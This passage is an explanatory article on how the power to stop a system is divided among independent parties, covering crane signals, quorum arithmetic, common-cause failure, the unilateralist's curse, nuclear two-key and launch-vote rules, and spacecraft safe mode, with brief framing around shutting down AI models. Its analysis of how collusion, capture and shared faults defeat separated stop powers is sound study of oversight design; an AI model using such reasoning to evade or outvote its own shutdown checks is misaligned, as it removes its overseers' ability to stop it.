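# Shutdown authority divided among independent parties

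## How stop powers combine: terms and arithmetic

Many machines, plants and computer systems can be stopped by more than one party, and those parties often do not answer to one another. A metro train has a driver, a control room and passengers with an emergency handle. An AI model may run on one company's chips, carry another company's name and be subject to a government's orders. Designers sometimes split the power to stop a system so that no single person can misuse it, or so that whoever is closest to the danger can act at once. In other cases nobody planned the split, and it follows from who owns which part. Whether planned or not, a split can lead to a late stop if the parties must agree first, or an unnecessary one if any of them can act alone. Working out how the separate powers combine is partly a matter of counting, which requires fixed terms.

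### A crane and the people who can stop it

On a building site, for example, a crane operator and a signal person on the ground can each stop a lift. The operator does it by hand, and the signal person by giving a stop signal. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires the operator to obey a stop signal no matter who gives it (*Signals—general requirements*, 2012, and the surrounding crane rules).

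The crane operator and the signal person hold different powers. *Stop authority* is the recognised right to order a halt. *Stop capacity* is the practical ability to halt a system or part of it, with or without the right to do so. The operator has both. The signal person has authority, and so does a passing welder, since anyone who becomes aware of a safety problem must alert the crew by giving the stop signal. But neither of them can work the brake, so they cannot stop the crane if the operator has fainted or decides to ignore them. A thief who cuts the crane's power cable has stop capacity without stop authority.

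Employers must provide a signal person when, for example, the crane operator cannot fully see the load's path or landing point. The signal person is useful because of *local knowledge*, which is what a party can observe from its own position and others cannot, or can only later. *Latency* is the time from a dangerous event to the moment a party's stop takes effect, including the time needed to notice the event, decide, send the order and carry it out. *Reach* means the parts of a system that a party's stop takes effect on. When a signal person works with several cranes, each signal must identify the crane it is for, and a stop meant for one crane does not stop the others.

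If a crane operator and signal person lose the ability to exchange signals, the operator must safely stop and wait until they regain contact and the operator receives a proper signal. This is close to an *expiring permission*, a permission to run that lapses unless someone renews it, so that silence leads to a stop. Proposals for AI chips with renewable licences use the same idea. Normally only one person may signal a crane at a time, but anyone may give the stop signal, so if the signal person motions "hoist" and a welder motions "stop", the operator stops. This is a *precedence rule*, which settles in advance which order to follow when orders conflict.

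A stopped crane may still have several tonnes hanging from it. OSHA's *Operation*, a companion rule, forbids the operator to leave the controls while the load is suspended, except under strict conditions that include barriers around the fall zone. A crane with its load in the air has not reached a *safe state*, a condition in which a halted system does no further harm. *Restart authority*, the right to decide that a halted system may run again, can belong to different people from those who stopped it. When the operator stops to discuss a safety problem with the signal person, work resumes only once both agree that it is solved. When the operator refuses a load as unsafe, the refusal stands until a qualified person determines that the load is safe. An action's *quorum* is the number of parties who must agree to it, k out of n. Between the operator and the signal person, stopping has a quorum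 of one out of two, and resuming after they discuss a safety problem has a quorum of two out of two.

Two people protect the site better than one only if they do not fail together. If both trust the same wrong figure for the load's weight, that is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault or deception defeats several supposedly independent parties at once. If they agree to ignore the wind to finish before the weekend, that is *collusion*, in which parties meant to check one another act together against the purpose of the rule. If a foreman takes over the radio and gives the operator every signal himself, that is *capture*, in which one party or an outsider gains control of powers that were meant to be separate.

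### Two opposite vetoes

The phrase "each party holds a veto" can describe two opposite arrangements. The operator and the signal person each hold a *veto on running*, the power to halt the system or keep it from starting by their own refusal. Suppose a manager changes the rule so that a lift stops only when both of them agree. Each now holds a *veto on stopping*, the power to keep the system running by refusing to agree to a halt, even if the other wants one.

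*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) uses the political science term "veto player" for an actor who must agree to any change to the status quo. A veto player can keep an idle machine from starting, as either of two officers can prevent a missile launch by leaving a key unturned, but can also keep a running machine going by refusing to agree to stop it. If permission to run expires, the machine stops by default, and those who want it to continue must get the veto players' agreement.

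Suppose that a system may run only while at least k of n parties consent. It stops as soon as the number of consents falls to k − 1. At that point n − (k − 1) parties have refused, so the number of refusals that stops the system is

n − k + 1.

With five parties and a quorum of one for running, stopping the system takes five refusals, so each party has a veto on stopping. If three of the five must consent to running, three refusals stop it. If all five must consent, one refusal stops it, so each party has a veto on running. By the same identity, if m of n parties must agree to stop a system, n − m + 1 refusals keep it running.

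Safety engineers use the same identity. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) works through a plant with five sensors, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. To avoid a false shutdown, at least four of the five must not give a false alarm. *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* (Lundteigen and Rausand) starts from the general rule that a group that needs k of its n components to work fails once n − k + 1 of them have failed.

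The identity also gives the number of parties an attacker must bribe or take over. If any one of five parties can order a stop, an attacker needs one of them to force a stop and all five to prevent one. With a quorum of three out of five, the attacker needs three in either case. The two counts always add up to n + 1, so for a given number of parties, a quorum that makes it harder to stop the system wrongfully also makes it easier to keep it running wrongfully.

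### Missed dangers and wrong stops

Honest parties also make mistakes. In this example, which uses invented figures, each party misses a real danger with probability 0.1 and calls for a stop with probability 0.02 when there is no danger. We assume for now that the parties' errors are independent.

If each party independently misses a danger with probability 0.1 and wrongly calls for a stop with probability 0.02, the combined error rates depend on how many parties must agree. When either of two parties can stop the system, a danger gets through only if both miss it, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and a wrong stop happens if at least one errs, with probability 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396. When both must agree to stop, a danger gets through if at least one misses it, with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the probability of a wrong stop falls to 0.02² = 0.0004. When two of three parties must agree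 to stop, a danger gets through if at least two miss it, with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The same calculation with 0.02 in place of 0.1 gives a wrong-stop probability of about 0.0012.

| Who can stop the system | Danger missed | Wrong stop | Danger missed if a tenth of each party's misses share one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Either of two | 0.01 | 0.0396 | 0.018 |
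| Two, only together | 0.19 | 0.0004 | 0.18 |
| Any two of three | 0.028 | 0.0012 | 0.033 |

Requiring two parties to agree before a shutdown makes a missed danger nearly twice as likely as letting one party act alone. Requiring a second signature on a stop order is therefore less cautious when the danger lies in letting the system keep running.

The better rule depends on how often danger occurs and how much harm each error does. If one occasion in a thousand is dangerous, the either-of-two rule produces about 40 wrong stops and one justified stop over a thousand occasions. It still does less total harm than the rule that both must agree if a missed danger is more than about 220 times as harmful as a wrong stop. On the same invented figures, and if adding the third party costs nothing, two of three does the least harm of these rules whenever a miss is between about 5 and about 2,100 times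 as harmful as a wrong stop. This wide range helps explain why engineers like the arrangement. The trade magazine PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) gives the usual assessment of two-of-three voting, which is that it improves on both kinds of error but is no better than the either-of-two rule on missed dangers or the both-must-agree rule on wrong stops.

This voting arithmetic is standard in functional safety, the engineering of automatic protection systems. Engineers in the field write 1oo2 ("one out of two") for a pair of devices in which either can trigger the shutdown, 2oo2 for a pair in which both must, and 2oo3 when two of three must. The field's basic standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, has formulas for missed dangers but none for wrong stops, as Ye points out, although a related standard, IEC 61511, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of wrong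 stops. Ye also explains that wrong stops are a safety problem as well as an expense. Operators lose trust in a system that trips too often and may then bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Each wrong stop also requires a restart, which creates new chances for human error. Wrong stops can therefore lead to missed dangers later, an effect the table does not include.

### When parties fail together

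The figure of 0.01 for two parties holds only if their misses are independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of each party's misses come from a cause that affects both at once, such as a false reading that both rely on. That shared cause makes both miss with probability 0.01. The remaining misses, with probability 0.09 for each party, coincide by chance with probability 0.09² = 0.0081. The total is about 0.018, nearly double the earlier figure. Adding parties exposed to the same cause helps little, because the probability that all of them miss can't fall below 0.01. With three parties, any of whom can stop the system, it is about 0.011, compared with 0.001 if their misses were independent.

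Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, and in real equipment shared failures can make up most of the risk. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives an example with two shutdown valves, either of which can close off the pressure. Each has about 2.1 dangerous hidden failures per million hours. Staff test the valves once a year, so a hidden failure lasts half a year on average, and a single valve would be unable to close a little under 1% of the time. If the two failed independently, the IEC formula would give a probability of about 0.00012 that neither closes on demand. With a beta factor of 10%, the probability is 0.00105, almost nine times as high, and shared causes account for about nine tenths of it.

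A beta factor of a tenth may be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed beta factors of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. Among shutdown valves, 68 of 279 dangerous hidden failures were part of common-cause events. These averages are rough because the installations differed greatly, and some had no common-cause events for certain types of equipment.

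They are also averages for valves and detectors, so they do not account for collusion or bribery. IEC 61508 does not fill that gap. Its third edition, expected in early 2027 (The 61508 Association, *Standards Development*), will cover malevolent action only as part of hazard and risk analysis, according to the scope note in Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. Collusion and capture need a separate analysis, and a low beta factor for two control rooms' hardware is not evidence that the people in them are independent.

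### The unilateralist's curse

The more parties can act alone, the likelier it is that one of them acts by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name. In their model N agents all care about the common good, and each can launch some initiative without the others. Nobody knows the initiative's true value. Each agent estimates it with a random error, independent of the others' errors, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is in fact harmful and each agent has probability p of thinking it good, then the probability that at least one goes ahead is

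1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an initiative has a true value of −1 and agents' estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts with probability 0.16. The probability that at least one agent acts is about one half with four agents and 0.58 with five. This happens even though no agent in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, and the most optimistic of many estimates tends to be too high.

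When any party can order a stop, the same model applies with the sign reversed, and the most alarmed party decides. Bostrom and colleagues include cases in which any member of a group can spoil an initiative, and treat them as formally equivalent to cases in which any member can undertake one. At the invented rate of 0.02 per party, the probability of a wrong stop is 0.0396 for two parties, 0.18 for ten and 0.64 for fifty. If all parties must agree before a system stops, the least alarmed party decides, so the curse favours letting the system run. Ten parties who each miss a danger with probability 0.1 will let the system continue with probability 0.65.

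One remedy they discuss is a majority vote. Another is for each agent to demand stronger evidence before acting alone, by asking what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had judged against it. In one version of their model, an agent should act only if its estimate of the initiative's value exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. Agents who reason this way can manage the curse without talking to each other. The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects on similar grounds to treating the curse as a flaw inherent in all agents. For stops, though, a party that waits for stronger evidence will miss more real dangers.

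How far the curse should count against a stop depends on whether others can undo the stop and whether the parties have equally good evidence. Bostrom and colleagues expect a milder problem when others can undo an action, although they warn of a wasteful tug-of-war between agents who disagree, such as one party stopping a machine and another restarting it. Mistakenly pausing a crane lift for five minutes does little harm. The basic model also assumes that the agents have equally good evidence. A signal person who sees a worker under the load is not the most mistaken member of the group, and a majority vote would let people who cannot see the worker overrule the one who can.

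The historical record gives some support to people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have done good on balance, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. They add that the record may mislead because successes may be easier to remember than failures. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, cites their concession against them. For shutdown rules, the curse is a good argument for requiring a quorum when a stop is costly and hard to reverse and all parties see much the same evidence. It gives little reason to prevent a stop by the only party close enough to see the danger, if others can soon review that decision.

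### Unequal parties and dangerous halts

Real parties are seldom interchangeable like those in the table. They can differ in how much each can stop, which can change the quorum even when the rules stay the same. Ye describes a pipeline with two shutdown valves in series, where closing either one stops the flow. If the same valves were on two parallel branches with different owners, each would stop only its own branch. Both would have to close to stop all the flow, even if each owner had full authority on paper to halt the whole line.

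The latency of a combined stop depends on how quickly each party responds and how many must act. Suppose three parties need one minute, five minutes and an hour to make a stop take effect. If any one is enough, the system halts after one minute. A quorum of two takes five minutes, and unanimity takes an hour. A stop that comes after the harm counts as a miss, so the same three parties can have a low miss rate for slow leaks and a very high one for fast fires.

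Unequal knowledge does the most damage when all parties must agree to stop the system. Suppose one party misses a danger with probability 0.02 and another, who can hardly see it, misses it with probability 0.9 (again invented figures). If either can stop the system alone, the probability of missing the danger is 0.018. If both must agree, it is 0.902. Sharing information would help the second party, but it would also make the parties less independent, because an operator who hears "all clear" from a respected colleague may stop looking. If half of each party's misses came to have a shared cause, the probability that both parties miss a danger in the first example would rise from 0.01 to about 0.053. The second party would then prevent only about half of the misses that one party makes alone.

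The table also assumes that every justified stop ends the danger, but stopping a chemical plant can create new hazards. CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, says process units are significantly more hazardous during startups and shutdowns than in normal operation. It cites a 2010 study which found that half of refinery process safety incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Stops caused by false alarms carry these risks too. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists stress on equipment and hazards during restoration among their possible effects.

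In one accident in CSB's digest, a distillation column had stopped without reaching a safe state. The column, at First Chemical Corporation in Pascagoula, Mississippi, had been idle for five weeks when it exploded in 2002, injuring three workers. Staff believed it was isolated and on standby, but it still held 1,200 gallons of a chemical that decomposes when hot, and steam leaking through manual valves kept heating the chemical until the column exploded.

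Restarting needs its own check, because a stop can change the system. AIChE (2024), the American chemical engineers' institute, warns that valves and equipment may not be in the same condition after a shutdown, and that an emergency shutdown may leave a process in a different state from a planned one. It calls for a readiness review, broader than the usual pre-startup check, after any shutdown. At a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia in 2008, staff restarted a pesticide unit after a long outage without first testing and calibrating the equipment. A vessel exploded during the restart, killing two people.

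## Nuclear launch: two keys, two governments and several votes

A nuclear missile in its silo is already in a safe state, so the event to prevent is the launch. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that nobody can disarm or recall an American land-based or submarine-launched missile once it has fired, so a power to stop one is useful only before launch. The US Air Force has two conflicting aims. It wants to be certain of launching when the president orders it ("positive control") and to prevent every other launch ("nuclear surety"), in the terms used in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*.

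### The two-person rule

The two-person rule covers routine maintenance as well as launches. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires at least two qualified people in "no-lone zones", the places where someone could tamper with a nuclear weapon or a critical component. Each must have passed a reliability check, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to spot a wrong act promptly. Someone who could not tell a repair from sabotage would not count. Each must also step in at once to stop an incorrect or unauthorised act. Staff must report any occasion on which one person alone had the chance to tamper, even if no one did.

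*Minuteman Missile*, the National Park Service's history of the missile fields in South Dakota, describes how the rule worked at launch during the Cold War. At the start of a shift, each of the two officers in an underground launch control centre put a padlock on a metal box that held the launch keys. If a launch order came over the radio, both officers had to agree that it was authentic. They would then unlock their padlocks, take one key each, buckle themselves in at separate consoles and turn the keys together on the commander's count. The consoles were 12 feet apart, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, so one person could not turn both keys.

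Because each officer can veto a launch, the two-key rule protects against an officer who wants to start a war alone, an officer who misreads a message, and an intruder who has overpowered only one of the crew. It fails if both officers wrongly agree to launch or if the same forged order deceives them both.

The keys were probably the weakest part of the arrangement. In *Notes from the No Lone Zone*, the computer scientist Blaze describes visiting a preserved silo of the Titan II, an older missile. Blaze concluded that a person left alone in the control centre could have bypassed the key switches with a short length of wire, because ordinary screws held the console panels in place. The safe for the keys and codes was of a type rated to resist forced entry for five minutes. This equipment would have delayed a lone officer only briefly, so it depended on a second officer being there to intervene.

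### Thor missiles and bombs on allied aircraft

Britain and the United States each held one of the two keys to the Thor missile. Thor had a range of about 1,500 miles, and the Americans planned to base it in Europe. President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Macmillan announced a broad agreement on it at Bermuda in March 1957. Twigge and Scott (2000) describe the missile as a useful way to repair relations after the Suez crisis, although Britain's Air Ministry was sceptical about it. From August 1958 the Americans sent 60 missiles to England for 20 Royal Air Force squadrons to operate, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history*. The missiles stayed in service until August 1963.

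A British officer and an American officer each held a key. The Strategic Air Command & Aerospace Museum's *Douglas SM-75/PGM-17A Thor* describes how British crews operated the missiles while American personnel controlled the warheads. Each government could therefore veto a launch by withholding the crews or warheads that the other needed. A launch also had to wait for whichever government was slower to decide.

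Control of American bombs on allied aircraft was not divided in a comparable way. US law required American custody of nuclear weapons until hostilities began. In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases. A declassified government memorandum published by the National Security Archive records the committee's view that American custody was "fictional" and that the allies in fact shared possession and control. Once an allied crew had a complete American bomb on its aircraft, the American custodians had stop authority, because they could refuse permission to use it. But they had very little stop capacity, because only force could keep the pilot from taking off and no device would make the bomb useless if he did.

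### Coded locks

The committee had already asked two consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into a technical remedy. After the tour it recommended electronic devices to the president, according to a committee paper in the National Security Archive. These became permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. An American custodian, who previously had to act to prevent misuse, could now withhold the code, and an ally who took the bomb without permission could not readily use it.

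President Kennedy gave the locks top priority, starting with Jupiter, another missile stationed with allies. A record in the National Security Archive shows that Deputy Defence Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told the committee this was a condition for sending more nuclear weapons to NATO forces. The *Document Library* of The President and the Bomb lists a national security memorandum on locks for NATO weapons from June 1962, and another from March 1963 that gave the project the highest national priority. The committee supported the locks but worried that the government might fit them to every weapon system before anyone had experience of using them.

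Officials disagreed about how much the locks would solve, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a National Security Archive text reposted by OpEdNews. One official, Stern, believed locks would safeguard American custody and control. Another, Pender, replied that a lock could not keep anyone from seizing a weapon or getting access to it, though it would probably remove the main motive for seizing one. The locks also would not prevent commanders in the field from using nuclear weapons too early. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought existing custody and control were satisfactory.

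A lock also protects nothing if everyone knows the code. Until 1977, the lock on the launch system of Minuteman, the land-based missile that the United States has had on alert since 1962, had a code of eight zeros that the crews knew, according to Blair (2015). Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 (Jacobson, 2018, *Q&A*). The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman, but Blair's documents are hard to reconcile with that. The 1973 technical manual lists 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches, and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. Such a step first appears in the manual of March 1978.

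The change came about because Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, wanted to save money by employing fewer crews and decided to let officers on duty take naps. Blair says that they had been sleeping on duty all along, in breach of the two-person rule. To compensate for having one officer asleep, the command removed the unlock code from the launch centres, so that crews would receive it only as part of a launch order from higher authority. According to the Department of Defense, officers still rest in turn during a shift, with at least one always awake.

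### Votes among launch centres

Minuteman also divides control of a launch among crews at different places. A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch control centres. Each centre has primary responsibility for ten missiles but can monitor and command all 50. When both officers in a centre turn their keys and switches together, they send one launch vote. A launch normally needs votes from two centres, but an airborne command post can supply the second vote.

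With five centres and a quorum of two, it takes four crews to block a launch. Either officer can withhold a crew's vote, but one officer cannot block the launch alone. Four officers can block it if each belongs to a different crew. Knight-Boyle notes that the launch would still go ahead if six officers refused but made up three whole crews.

A centre can also try to cancel an authorised launch, but several other centres can override it, according to Wiese. This rule gives launching precedence. It keeps one hostile or mistaken crew from disabling the squadron, but it also limits what one crew with good reason to object can do.

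As a back-up, the system can also launch on a single vote, in case an attack leaves only one centre working. Because no second crew has checked that vote, a delay before launch could make this safer. In a hypothetical scheme, one vote starts a clock, and any other centre can cancel the launch before the clock runs out. Three other centres need 2, 5 and 20 minutes to notice the vote, find out whether the order is real and send a cancellation. A one-minute delay is too short for any of them, ten minutes is enough for two, and thirty minutes is enough for all three. If the delay is too short, the slower centres can't use their authority to cancel.

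A delay holds up a justified launch by the same amount. During an incoming attack, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide before the ability to respond was at risk, according to estimates that Knight-Boyle cites, so a thirty-minute delay would defeat the purpose of the missiles. The hypothetical scheme also treats silence as consent, the opposite of an expiring permission. If an attacker destroyed the other centres or cut their lines, nobody would cancel and the missiles would launch, which is useful for retaliation but dangerous if the single vote came from a rogue crew.

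Centres that share a network can all lose contact at once. In October 2010 a fault affected all five launch centres of a Wyoming squadron and disrupted communication with 50 missiles for nearly 45 minutes. According to American Forces Press Service's *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, the cause appeared to be a launch centre transmitting in the wrong time slot. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the jam to 50 people speaking at once on one walkie-talkie frequency. A cancellation sent over that network during the fault might not have got through.

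Blair describes a delay that gave a security team time to act against an accidental launch. In 1962 an alarm could indicate that a missile had met about half of the conditions for launch, so that one more error might start the countdown. The crew's manual called for an immediate calibration of the missile, which would prevent an accidental launch for about two hours and forty minutes. In that time a security team could drive to the silo and park its truck on the lid, in the hope that the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew aside. Blair says that teams parked trucks on silo lids a number of times during the Cold War.

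Each silo also has a simpler stop, a safety switch. Maintenance workers who enter the silo turn a key in the switch, which breaks a circuit so that a launch command cannot ignite the missile's first stage. The switch stops only one missile, but it works however the launch centres vote. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015) proposes turning the key at every silo. There were then 450 silos, at least three miles apart. Crews would presumably have to visit them again before the missiles could fire, which would add a long delay to any launch.

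### Collusion

Two keys offer much less protection when the people holding them can talk to each other. In this invented example, one officer in 10,000 would launch a missile wrongly. If officers acted independently, the chance that both members of a crew would do so would be 1 in 100 million. But a crew spends 24 hours together underground, and an officer who wants to launch can try to persuade or threaten the other. If the partner gives in one time in ten, the chance is about

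2 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 2 in 100,000.

The factor of two accounts for the fact that either officer could start the plot. The resulting risk is 2,000 times the risk with independent officers, and only five times lower than the risk of trusting one officer. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from persuasion. Halving the share of dangerous officers would halve the risk from persuasion, and so would making partners half as likely to give in.

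Requiring a second crew reduces the risk further. On the same figures, if any of a squadron's five crews could launch alone, the chance of a wrongful launch would be about 1 in 10,000. If two crews must vote, a plotter has to win over a partner and then find another crew in which both officers agree. The chance falls to about 4 in a million if the plotters can approach all four other crews, and to 1 in a million if the first crew to refuse stops the plot by reporting it. Unlike someone who can act alone, the plotter has to recruit three people, any of whom could raise the alarm.

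Missile crews have colluded, though over small things. The National Park Service history describes an officer who wanted to listen to a football game on the radio system that Strategic Air Command used for unannounced checks. An officer at another launch centre agreed to answer the check in his place and pass on any information by telephone. Working at separate sites did not prevent the two from deceiving their superiors together. The sleeping crews that Blair describes are a wider example, because the Air Force knew of the breach and tolerated it. None of these officers was trying to launch a missile, and someone who would cover for a colleague during a football game would presumably not help start a war. Their conduct is no basis for estimating the one-in-ten figure, but it suggests that officers may not report a breach they consider harmless.

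The Air Force tries to keep dangerous people away from nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program, which monitors whether those with access are mentally, physically and personally fit for the work. It is hard to judge how well this works. IDGA's *Air Force Strips 17 Officers of Missile Launch Duty After Test Failings* reports that in April 2013 the Air Force removed 17 launch officers at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota over alleged incompetence and code violations. Supervisors caught them, but only after the officers had qualified and served. Blair also cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013. Most of these may have had nothing to do with screening, since they included mechanical failures, but some were intentional violations of safety rules.

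According to Wiese, the screening programme weeds out people who are more likely to launch without an order, but also people who are less likely to turn their keys when ordered. It may therefore reduce wrongful launches while also removing officers who would refuse a bad order.

Banks and casinos that require two people for a task often rotate staff and assign partners at the last minute, so that colleagues have less chance to conspire. Titan II crews seem to have done the opposite, training together, scheduling shifts and leave together, and keeping the same partners for months or years. Blaze suggests that this could have left close colleagues open to the same temptations and errors, but supposes that the Air Force wanted teams that worked well under pressure. Blaze cites no incident to support either point. A long-standing partner might be easier to persuade but also quicker to notice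 that something was wrong.

Separation can work even when screening has failed and partners are friends. Under current U.S. Air Force rules, when a maintenance team secures an emptied launch centre behind two combination locks, no member may know both combinations. Guards at the entrance to a no-lone zone cannot count as the second person for someone inside. An older set of Air Force rules forbids any individual or code-handling team to have access to codes that together reveal what a launch requires. Removing the unlock code from the launch centres in 1977 was probably the strongest measure of this kind. Until then, two crews who agreed to launch had everything they needed, but after the change even all ten officers of a squadron would have lacked the code.

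Nobody has ever fired a Minuteman missile in combat, but that record is weaker evidence than it appears. If wrongful launches happened at random about once every 21 years, 64 years without one would still occur about one time in twenty. The case for separating codes from crews therefore rests mainly on the capabilities it denies a plotter.

### Keeping vetoes from blocking a real order

Each added veto on launching also lets someone block an order that the president has the right to give. A threat of retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it, so planners worried about refusals, dead crews and broken communications as well as rogue officers. The memorandum on the Joint Committee's study raises a similar concern that NATO forces could be overrun at the border by conventionally armed opponents while waiting for their supreme commander's permission to use tactical nuclear weapons.

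One early answer was to give permission in advance. In 1956 Eisenhower authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. By 1959 certain commanders could also use nuclear weapons to respond to a major attack if they had no time or means to reach the president. A failed telephone line could then no longer prevent a response, but more people could decide to use nuclear weapons. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

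Standing orders in force until 1968 called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson revised them on the recommendation of his senior security advisers. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal advance permission appears to have ended in 1992, but submarine crews that had lost contact with their commanders remained technically able to launch until 1997. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the risks of advance permission had come to outweigh the benefits. Better warning and communications had also made it less necessary.

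Adding crews was another answer, and it did not require anyone to give up the final decision. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each officer fails to turn a key one time in ten, whether from conscience, injury or confusion. A crew of two would then fail to vote 19% of the time. With five crews, any two of which are enough, a legitimate launch would fail only about 0.6% of the time if the failures are independent. Requiring two crews also prevents any one crew from launching alone. *Death from below* (2025), a report on a visit to a Wyoming missile base, states that no individual can fire a weapon or block a launch.

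Planners also provided a way to launch the missiles without the crews. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* describes a prompt that missile crews must answer every six hours. If a crew does not respond within ten minutes, the missiles can then receive a launch command from an aircraft. Nothing launches automatically, because the missiles still need a valid code from outside, but the crew can no longer block a launch by doing nothing. Wiese adds that an aircraft could launch the missiles even if every crew in the complex had been compromised.

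None of these votes applies to the president, who can order a nuclear strike even if every adviser in the room objects. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but launch crews underground have almost no information about why an order has come or whether an attack is under way. The senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command have the information needed to question an order, but they do not hold the launch keys. Kehler expects those officers to ask questions and says he cannot imagine them simply carrying out an illegal order, though he concedes it is theoretically possible.

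Senior officials have twice tried to add an informal check. In 1974 Defence Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to seek approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon gave a launch order. Around the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if such an order came. Knight-Boyle points out that officers lower in the chain had no obligation to follow either instruction. Schlesinger and Milley might have delayed a launch order, but they had no authority to stop it.

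## Spacecraft: stopping a machine hours away

Missile crews have little time because an attack may be under way, whereas people on Earth learn of a fault in a distant spacecraft only minutes or hours after it happens. Engineers therefore give the craft's own computers most of the authority to stop it, under rules written months or years earlier by people who did not know what the circumstances would be. The controllers on duty can study the circumstances, but their commands arrive long after the event.

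### The delay formula

Let L be the time a radio signal takes to travel one way. If something breaks at time zero, the news reaches Earth at L at the earliest. If controllers then need a time D to decide, their command leaves at L + D and arrives at

2L + D.

If a signal takes time L to travel between the spacecraft and the ground, and the ground staff take time D to respond to a fault by sending a stop command, they see its effect 3L + D after the fault occurs. However quick the staff are, the latency of a stop from the ground can't fall below 2L.

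When Mars is 20 light-minutes away, a command responding to an event on a spacecraft there arrives at least 40 minutes after the event. If the controllers take 15 minutes to agree, the command arrives after 55 minutes, and they learn whether it worked after 75. The delay changes as the planets move. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *The Fobos mission*, Soviet engineers upgraded their ground stations to work with craft up to 400 million kilometres away, a distance a signal takes about 22 minutes to cross.

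The extreme case is Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977 and which has travelled farther than any other human-made object. It reached one light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion kilometres, on 18 November 2026, according to *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs both Voyagers for NASA. At that distance, if a part fails on a Monday morning, controllers find out on Tuesday morning. Their command can reach the spacecraft on Wednesday morning at the earliest, and they will see the result on Thursday.

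| Craft | One-way delay (L) | Earliest arrival of a command after an event (2L) | Earliest sight of the result (3L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite 36,000 km above the equator | 0.12 seconds | 0.24 seconds | 0.36 seconds |
| Craft at Mars, 20 light-minutes away | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Voyager 2 in August 2023 | 18.5 hours | 37 hours | 55.5 hours |
| Voyager 1 in November 2026 | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |

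The decision time D can be much longer than the signal delay, because finding a fault usually takes several questions and answers. Each exchange takes 2L, so ten exchanges take 20 days with Voyager 1 but less than seven hours with a craft 20 light-minutes away. Voyager 1 developed such a fault just before it reached one light-day from Earth. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that on 14 November the team learned that the craft had stopped sending science and engineering data. It was still sending its carrier signal, the radio wave that normally carries the data, but with nothing encoded in it (Foust, 2026, *Light-day journey*). On 27 November NASA was still diagnosing the problem (Tangermann, 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*). A similar fault appeared in November 2023, and engineers did not fix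 it until June 2024. A round trip took less than two days then, so they spent nearly all of those seven months working out what to do.

Controllers also don't listen to every craft all the time. If the next scheduled session starts a time W after the news could have arrived, the latency grows to 2L + W + D. For a craft fairly close to Earth, W can be far larger than L.

### Safe mode and the right to restart

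Engineers call the on-board rules fault protection. The craft's computers compare readings such as temperature, voltage and direction with set limits. If a reading is out of range, the computers can switch off the suspect part and use a spare. If that isn't enough, they put the craft into *safe mode*. The craft then stops its planned activities, keeps its power and temperature steady, tries to stay in contact with Earth and waits for instructions. JPL says the aim is to give engineers time to diagnose the issue and take action.

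A spacecraft in safe mode must usually keep its solar panels facing the Sun and its heaters running, because a craft with everything switched off may freeze or run out of power. Cold probably ended the mission of Spirit, an American Mars rover that stopped communicating in March 2010. According to NASA's *Beyond Earth* (2018), its survival heaters most likely could not keep it warm enough, and more than 1,300 commands from Earth brought no reply.

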